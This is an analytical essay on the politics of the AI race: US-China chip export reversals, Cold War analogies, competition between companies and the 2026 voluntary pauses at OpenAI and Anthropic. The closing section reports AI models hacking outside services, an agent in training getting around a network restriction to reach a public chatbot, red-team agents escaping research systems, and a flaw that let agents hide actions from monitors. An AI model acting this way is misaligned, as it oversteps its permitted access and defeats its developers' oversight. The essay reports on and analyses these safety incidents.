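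The opposite idea is that the state directs national champions, which are companies it supports and uses to beat foreign rivals. Lutnick's letter fits this idea better, because it forced a leading company to change its product and accept closer supervision. But an American company had supplied the complaint against Fable, and Sacks publicly attacked the new restrictions as a threat to America's lead over China. He wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Altman supported safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". If this was a national strategy, several of the people it was meant to help opposed it. The Pentagon also tried to direct Anthropic and failed.

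To predict which company will win a dispute, it helps to ask which official can act without anyone else's agreement, and whom that official listens to. This is more useful than the argument that a few companies need only capture a few offices, which may be true but doesn't explain which of them will win. Lutnick could restrict a model with one letter, so a warning from Amazon could matter within days. Hegseth could ban a supplier from his own department but not from the others. The executive order needed Trump's signature, so a conversation with him on the morning of 21 May mattered more that day than weeks of negotiation between agencies.

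## Why did Washington and Beijing both reverse course on AI chip sales?

In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, over Beijing's objections. By the end of 2025 the two governments had nearly swapped positions. Trump was offering Chinese companies a better chip than the one he had banned that spring, while Chinese officials were discouraging those companies from buying any American chips. In November 2026 Washington tightened its controls again.

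The dispute is mostly about two chips made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier American limits. It is most useful for inference, which means running a trained model. The H200 is much stronger and can also train large models. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are better still, and the United States does not allow their export to China.

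| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops exports of the H20 | Objects to the controls |
| July 2025 | Promises to license the H20 again | Summons Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip |
| August 2025 | Agrees to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China | Steers companies away from the H20 |
| October 2025 | Agrees to a trade truce | Announces wide controls on rare earths, then suspends them under the truce |
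| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales | Does not say whether it will let the chips in |
| January 2026 | Publishes a licensing rule for the H200 | Blocks the chips at customs, then conditionally approves some purchases |
| July and August 2026 | An official calls shipments "minimal" | Lets in the first H200s under import licences |
| November 2026 | Restricts China's remote access to advanced chips | Still withholds large-scale imports, and threatens countermeasures |

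### The H20, banned and unbanned

Supporters of the April ban saw the H20 as the last gap in the controls, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the policy. Newer models reason at length and carry out tasks on their own, and both take a lot of inference, so a chip that was good at inference, like the H20, had become more valuable than when officials drew up the earlier limits.

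Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a ban would push Chinese customers to Huawei and other local chip makers, while sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits his personal lobbying with persuading Trump to drop the ban. Sacks, then the White House AI czar, agreed with Huang. As recently as March, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company had dared to suggest selling China the best American AI hardware.

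Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick to object to the sales, but they had no power over licences. Lutnick, who did, defended the sales on television, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He also tied the sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China.

In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. This gave the government a financial reason to let the sales continue. The payment is hard to explain as a security measure because it did not limit what a Chinese buyer could do with the chips.

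Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy the H20. The insult may have contributed to that decision, especially given China's memory of the opium trade, but Beijing had wanted to replace foreign chips for years. Phenomenal World also says China's internet regulator, the CAC, then banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. That claim is probably too broad, because press reports at the time described an order covering only one model, the RTX Pro 6000D.

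### The H200 and its conditions

China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in October 2025, and Trump and Xi agreed to a truce later that month. The truce included an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*.

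In early December, Huang met Trump and Republican senators. The Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, then disappeared from the annual defence bill, and Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, presents the events in this order. The order suggests that Huang's meetings had influence, but either his months of earlier lobbying or Trump's recent deal with Xi could have been enough without them.

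The Commerce Department published its rule on 15 January 2026. Officials, who had previously refused applications by default, would now consider each one individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which were then subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose to collect its share on imports.

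Chinese companies commented, through Nvidia, on the US conditions for chip sales. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that Commerce had shared its proposed terms with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, and Teter passed these on in a call with US agencies at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) relies on a congressional committee's summary of Teter's testimony. It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result of the feedback, but the episode shows an American seller and its Chinese customers both asking officials in Washington for easier terms.

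By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two chipmakers had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Pentagon normally gets to review export licences, but its advice on these has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it objected and was overruled or never objected.

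### The chips in Hong Kong

Chips with an American export licence still needed Beijing's approval to enter China. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had told agents the H200 was not permitted. Before the end of the month, Chinese officials had conditionally approved purchases by a few large companies, but few of the chips arrived for some time afterwards.

In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, attributes this to the Information, a technology publication. The first licensed deliveries followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*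 (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

Unnamed people told Reuters that by November several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong until they were allowed into the mainland. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, which is far too little for an H200. Nvidia may not yet have sold many of the chips held in Hong Kong, or the estimate may be too high.

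Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow. The officials who held them back wanted to protect Chinese chip makers and reduce dependence on the United States. Their identities are less clear. The industry ministry and the NDRC did not answer Reuters' questions, and no published account describes who argued for what before the July permissions.

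### The seller's fall and return

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. American investigators are examining whether it sent restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The scandal exposed a dispute inside the cabinet. Officials from several agencies had wanted Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies. According to unnamed sources cited in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), Bessent confronted Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room two days after the midterms, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The sources said Lutnick had resisted the listing for a year because he feared escalating the trade war. A Commerce spokesperson called the story false and said the two men "had no such conversation".

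Bessent made the complaint publicly on 13 November. He told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen", as Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports. A committee led by Commerce formally makes these decisions, but Curi and Caputo's sources say Kessler told other agencies that this one was up to Lutnick. Commerce had not added any company to the list in more than a year.

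Bessent's account of the policy was confusing. He said Trump had made it clear that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Trump had publicly approved sales of the H200, the H100's stronger successor, eleven months earlier. A week after his first statement, Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions.

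On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Pressure from Congress, Beijing's import limits and Huang's absence could each have contributed.

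Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as CEO within days. Trump pressed the directors to do so, and Vance helped make the case, according to an unnamed source in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump said afterwards that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that Huang told lawmakers in early December that he still opposed a complete ban on sales to China. Lutnick has agreed to testify to Congress about Nvidia, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

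### A strategy, or whoever was winning?

Someone who treats the United States as a unitary actor could say it wanted to keep the newest chips for itself and have China depend on older American ones. That would explain why Trump allowed the H200 and not Blackwell. It could also explain why he moved from the H20 to the H200, since Beijing had turned down the weaker chip and would find a better one harder to refuse. The November rule fits too, because it targeted the most advanced chips and left H200 sales legal.

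Another possible strategy was to trade chips for minerals. This would explain why both relaxations came during or soon after talks about rare earths, and why Commerce went more than a year without adding a company to its blacklist. But it is hard to square with the November rule, which Washington published three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, despite the understanding that it would impose no new technology restrictions. American officials had complained that China was sending too few rare earths, so the rule might have been meant as pressure. The rule also appeared less than a week after Huang's resignation, which seems too close to be a coincidence.

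Neither strategy explains the April 2025 ban well. A government that wanted China to depend on the H20 would not have banned it. Trump could have banned the chip to trade away the ban later, but there is no public evidence that anyone planned this.

Shifting coalitions explain the American reversals more easily. Officials who wanted tight controls got their way in April, but Huang won Trump over by July. He and his allies won again in December. His resignation then weakened the case for sales, just as Bessent and Rubio were pushing for tougher enforcement. Their departments helped draft the November curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

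This explanation relies on hindsight, since an analyst can always name a winning coalition once the decision is known. It also mispredicts some officials' views if we infer them from their jobs. Bessent ran the trade talks with China, so he had the most obvious reason to avoid upsetting Beijing. Yet he reportedly wanted Megaspeed blacklisted, while Lutnick worried about the trade war. Personal rivalry may have mattered, because both men had wanted to be Treasury secretary.

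Critics suggest that money influenced Trump. He owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he cannot direct them. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, has pointed to a reported $25 million gift that Nvidia made for the White House ballroom months before the H200 approval. The shares and the gift are good reasons for Congress to investigate, but they do not show that money changed a decision.

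A single strategy explains Beijing's decisions better than Washington's. Beijing's choices all fit a government that wants to be independent of American chips without crippling its AI companies in the meantime. It discouraged purchases of the H20, but later allowed a limited number of H200s because they were useful for training and Chinese chips could not yet match them. It reserved as much inference work as possible for Chinese chip makers, who need customers to improve.

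But a compromise between ministries that wanted to protect Huawei and companies that wanted Nvidia chips would look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the companies' lobbying changed the limits. It is also unclear why customs officers refused the H200 in January and other officials then approved purchases within weeks, or why sellers sent so many chips to Hong Kong before they had permission to deliver them. Mixed signals from different agencies could explain both, as could a deliberate attempt to keep Nvidia and Washington guessing.

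### What each side could have inferred

Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Trump treated chip controls as negotiable and was easier to deal with than Congress or his own security officials, and some analysts think they did. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in comments carried by NDTV that Beijing knew divisions inside the administration were driving the November curbs, and that it should negotiate with the "friendly pockets" of Trump's team. If so, Beijing was treating the United States as several decision-makers rather than one.

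Beijing could not infer that the United States had stopped trying to hold back Chinese AI. Washington might have allowed H200 sales to make China dependent, in exchange for minerals or as a favour to Huang, and each motive implied something different about what it would do next. If the sales were in exchange for minerals, Beijing could expect to keep buying the chips for as long as it exported rare earths. If they were a favour to Huang, they could end as soon as he resigned. Congress might also end them, whatever Trump had intended, with bills to let it block licences and to require location tracking in advanced chips.

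American officials could infer that Beijing was willing to give up some computing power now to build its own chip industry. They had less reason to conclude that Huang's plan to keep China dependent on American chips was working, since Beijing kept refusing most of them. Amodei had argued in January that China would develop its own chips whether or not it could buy American ones, and that sales would only help it in the meantime. Beijing's behaviour supports his first claim, but the second is harder to judge because so few H200s arrived.

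Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and Beijing expected them to keep most of their H200s abroad, so the number of chips that crossed the border understated how much American computing power they were using. The import limits were therefore not a sign of a lack of interest in frontier AI, or proof that Chinese chips were already good enough. The November rule may make the companies' needs easier to see. If Beijing now lets the chips in Hong Kong cross the border, the companies probably relied heavily on the computing power they rented abroad.

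## How can internal politics speed up a race?

Bargaining inside the American government both loosened and tightened the rules on chip sales. But some kinds of internal politics push mostly towards speed, and can do so even if no leader has decided to go faster. The table describes four of them.

| Cause | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| People who estimate a foreign threat gain money, budgets or votes if it looks large | They choose the high end of an uncertain range, and leaders act on it | The country speeds up against a rival that may be further behind than it thinks |
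| Factions want different things but need each other's support | They settle on a programme that gives each of them something | The government builds something few of them wanted in that form, and the rival reacts |
| Companies in one country fear losing customers, staff and investors to each other | Each brings launches forward or shortens testing | The whole country moves faster, with or without a foreign rival |
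| Several actors can each take a risky step alone | The one who thinks the risk is smallest takes it | The least cautious actor decides for everyone |

### Estimates by people who gain from a large threat

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies could not yet count Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviets could build. In 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American politicians began to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour.

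By 1960, estimates of the Soviet missile force differed according to who made them. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, expected roughly 200 missiles by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for that money, expected about 50, and the CIA expected about 150. Stuart Symington, a senator who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and Kennedy made the same charge in his 1960 campaign.

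Photographs from the first spy satellites ended the argument. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number may have been as low as four. The United States was already ahead. Kennedy had asked Congress in March to pay for more submarine-launched missiles and for factories that could produce the Minuteman, a new land-based missile, twice as fast. He kept building even after the gap had vanished, and the Air Force eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Khrushchev probably sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up.

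Self-interest explains only part of the mistake. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate was closer to the Air Force's than to the Navy's. Khrushchev was lying about Soviet missiles, and nobody in Washington had good evidence against him. The services' interests seem to explain which end of a very wide range of estimates each preferred. Better evidence soon narrowed the range, but too late to stop the programmes that the high estimates had helped to justify.

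*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looks for something similar in AI. The study concerns the race narrative, the claim that a country must move faster because a rival country is racing it to advanced AI. It traces how technology companies and their allies have used the claim since 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and which policies they wanted. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a companion article, Liu sets what people said about China beside their contracts, investments and requests to the government. They used the claim for very different purposes:

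- **Public money.** In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites. An unnamed official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- **Military contracts.** Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
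- **Lighter regulation.** In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test powerful models for safety. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- **Chip rules.** Amodei used the claim to argue for tighter export controls, and Nvidia used it to argue for looser ones.

OpenAI's submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the mixing of economic and security goals a "critical asset" to American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

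Some who promoted the claim had no product to sell. Liu names Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. The foundation funded two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, is Transformer's editor.

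These examples show that many people who warned about China also stood to gain, but not that their warnings changed policy. Testing that would require comparing these cases with companies that asked for similar favours without mentioning China, to see which got more. Amodei also cited China to argue for tighter chip controls while Nvidia cited it to argue for looser ones, so citing China cannot explain why one side won.

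There is more direct evidence that fear of a rival can lead officials to accept less safety. When Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, he said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes the Trump administration as often using the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and its limits on AI regulation. Trump might have wanted both policies even without a race.

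American talk of a race can also weaken advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but it illustrates how a slogan meant for Americans could change who wins an argument in Beijing. Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) urge the United States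 not to provoke a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

Anthropic would say that the rivalry predates the talk of a race. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, hacking and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and that the Chinese army is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Like Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic objects to the word "race", but it wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that a close contest would be dangerous, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and governments might avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the race framing but finds that national security concerns are central to it, as well as commercial ones.

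Anthropic has an interest in rules that hold back its Chinese competitors. But people can sincerely believe a claim they profit from, and the claim can be true. Transformer accepts that some promoters of the race narrative are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

The reply is convincing about what China can do, but less so about what Beijing wants. Anyone can test a public Chinese model, so Chinese abilities are much easier to measure than Soviet missiles were in 1958. But the American analysts of the 1950s knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce, and went wrong by assuming that the Soviets would produce it. An American who infers from DeepSeek's models that the Chinese state is racing to AGI may be making the same mistake.

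### Compromises that few people wanted

On 18 September 1967 McNamara, still defence secretary, gave a speech in San Francisco about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), designed to shoot down incoming warheads. He spent most of it explaining that a large defence against the Soviet Union would be useless, because the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it and both countries would have spent a fortune for nothing. Near the end he announced that the United States would build a small ABM system anyway, to defend against China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach America.

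Morton Halperin, who worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, tried to explain this odd speech in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). In his account, the main participants wanted different things. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large system against the Soviet Union, and the Army, which would run it, had spent years developing the technology. Powerful senators, including Richard Russell, agreed with the Chiefs, and Congress had voted money for ABMs that McNamara had not requested. McNamara wanted no system. President Johnson expected to face an election in 1968 and feared that the Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap", much as Kennedy had used the missile gap against them in 1960.

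Johnson did not want to overrule either the Chiefs or McNamara. He first gained time by proposing talks with the Soviets, but their premier, Alexei Kosygin, refused to discuss limits on defences when he met Johnson in June 1967. Johnson then settled on a small system. McNamara could present it as a defence against China and hope to prevent anything larger. The Chiefs and their allies in the Senate could treat it as the first stage of the larger system they wanted. Johnson could tell voters that he was defending the country.

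The compromise also affected how the Army carried out the decision. The Army planned to put several of the first sites near large cities, where they would be useful if the system later grew. Residents protested, and in 1969 President Nixon redirected the programme to protect missile bases. The Army completed only one site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

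The compromise sped up the arms race compared with what McNamara preferred, but slowed it compared with what the Chiefs wanted. Nixon's officials also argued that an ABM programme gave them something to trade away in the talks that led to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Another objection is that Johnson made the final decision and could have refused. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that explanations like Halperin's let presidents escape responsibility for their own choices. But Johnson's fear of the next election, which explains much of the outcome, is also part of internal politics.

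Whether a compromise speeds up a race depends largely on how the factions reach it. If they argue over one number, they usually end up in the middle, as when the 2026 executive order reduced the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30. If each faction instead gets its own project, nobody has to give anything up, and the total can exceed what any of them would have chosen. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, called this logrolling in *Myths of Empire* (1991). In Germany before 1914, industrialists and the navy got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which angered Russia, though few Germans had set out to make enemies of both countries.

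The AI Action Plan of 2025 looks somewhat like logrolling. According to Transformer's summary, it offered fewer regulations, quicker construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Software companies, builders and defence contractors could each find something they liked, and none of these projects required another group to accept less. But officials may simply have agreed with the whole list. Showing that they traded support for one project in return for another would take an insider's account like Halperin's.

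### Companies that race each other

American companies would have reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks managers at Google declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

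Testing can suffer in these contests. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported, relying partly on unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The timing does not prove that OpenAI hurried because of Google, but competition with China seems an unlikely reason.

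Investors add to the pressure by looking for the company that will get ahead of the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Investors who believe this have a reason to pay for speed, and it matters little to them whether the company left behind is Chinese or American. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, goes further and claims that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not.

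Chinese companies also compete with each other. When DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within weeks. A foreign observer could easily have mistaken this price war for a government plan to win the market.

A domestic contest can become an international one when foreign officials misread it. If OpenAI and Google hurry because of each other, officials in Beijing may see a national push and respond to it. Companies in both countries can then point to the foreign threat when they ask their governments for help.

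Foreign competition also matters in its own right. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Competition does not always make companies less careful. A bank may choose the supplier with the fewest accidents, and Anthropic has long presented its safety work as a reason to trust its models. But customers can only reward care they can see, and they may never learn that a company skipped a test, though they notice a late launch immediately.

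Domestic competition also weakens Anthropic's argument for a long lead over China. Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Such a lead might let a government regulate with less fear of Beijing, but it would give Anthropic much less room if OpenAI were still only weeks behind, as it roughly was with Mythos in the spring of 2026. The lead would give American companies time for safety work only if someone stopped them from using it to race each other.

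### When one actor is enough

Five careful companies can be more dangerous than one, even if none of them is trying to win. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when each of several actors can take a step that affects everyone and must judge privately whether it is a good idea.

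Suppose five companies could each publish the weights of a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each tests its own version, but the tests are imperfect, so each company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If the companies judge independently, the chance that all five decide not to publish is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 per cent.

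The general formula, for *n* independent actors who each have a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With ten companies instead of five, the risk rises to 65 per cent. For five companies together to pose the same 10 per cent risk as a single company, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2 per cent. A company could publish without being greedy or reckless, simply because its tests happened to miss the danger.

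In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Most of the people with access presumably kept to Meta's terms, but once one copy was public, Meta could no longer decide whether to release the weights more widely. No catastrophe followed, so the case doesn't prove that making the weights public was a mistake.

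The formula suits publishing weights better than launching an ordinary chatbot, because a company can withdraw a chatbot when problems appear. It also assumes that the companies judge independently, but in practice they hire each other's staff, use similar tests and watch each other's launches.

If all five companies saw the same evidence and always drew the same conclusion from it, they would succeed or fail together, and the risk would fall to 10 per cent, the same as for one company. Sharing information can reduce the risk further if the companies' tests have different weaknesses, because a company that finds no danger would have good reason to look again if four others had found one. Sharing the same bad test is less useful, since all five companies could miss the same danger. But a company in a race may not want to tell competitors what its unreleased model can do.

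A joint rule changes the probabilities more. The next table again assumes five independent companies. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe one.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model goes out | Chance that a safe model stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
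| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone's consent almost removes the risk of publishing a dangerous model, but it blocks many good ones, and a company could use its veto to hurt a competitor. A majority vote does well at both stopping dangerous models and letting good ones through. But if publishing a dangerous model could do far more harm than delaying a safe one, it would make sense to require four or five votes instead.

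The formula leaves out one way that racing makes the problem worse. Once one company has released a risky model, the others can argue that theirs would add little danger, so they become more likely to release them. A voluntary vote would be fragile because a company that lost could release its model anyway, which would give the others the same argument. A joint rule therefore needs someone who can enforce it. Congress could impose one on American companies, but no existing court or agency could impose it on both American and Chinese companies.

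## What inside companies and governments can slow a race?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their own work in 2026, although no court or agency made American AI companies slow down together. The three were competing hard with one another at the time, so their slowdowns are useful evidence of what can make a company stop.

| What the company held back | For how long | Trigger | Who decided | What rivals did |
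|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The July break-in at Hugging Face; signs that its Astra model was unusually good at hacking | OpenAI, without naming individuals | Anthropic also halted some work |
| OpenAI, September: training and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI, without naming individuals | No matching pause reported |
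| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October launch cancelled, with no new date given in September | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Anthropic, summer: external hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Apparently its own models' break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, without naming individuals | OpenAI was also holding back training |
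| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Pretraining until at least January; no end date for the release halt | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI; Google kept launching models |
| Meta: release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | Meta, which Zuckerberg controls | Unclear |

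### How the pauses began and ended

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. Staff then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was that early tests suggested Astra, its next flagship model, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework calls Critical. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That wording suggests the government had not ordered the delay.

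OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Its new safeguards will also keep using computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the model itself uses.

The September pause resulted from an incident on 20 September, when a model that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applied, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

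Before restarting model training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws those agents had used. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

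OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

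Anthropic described its summer halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It has also postponed an earlier stage of development, pretraining, from November to January. Pretraining, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data, is the longest and most expensive stage. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

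### What made them stop?

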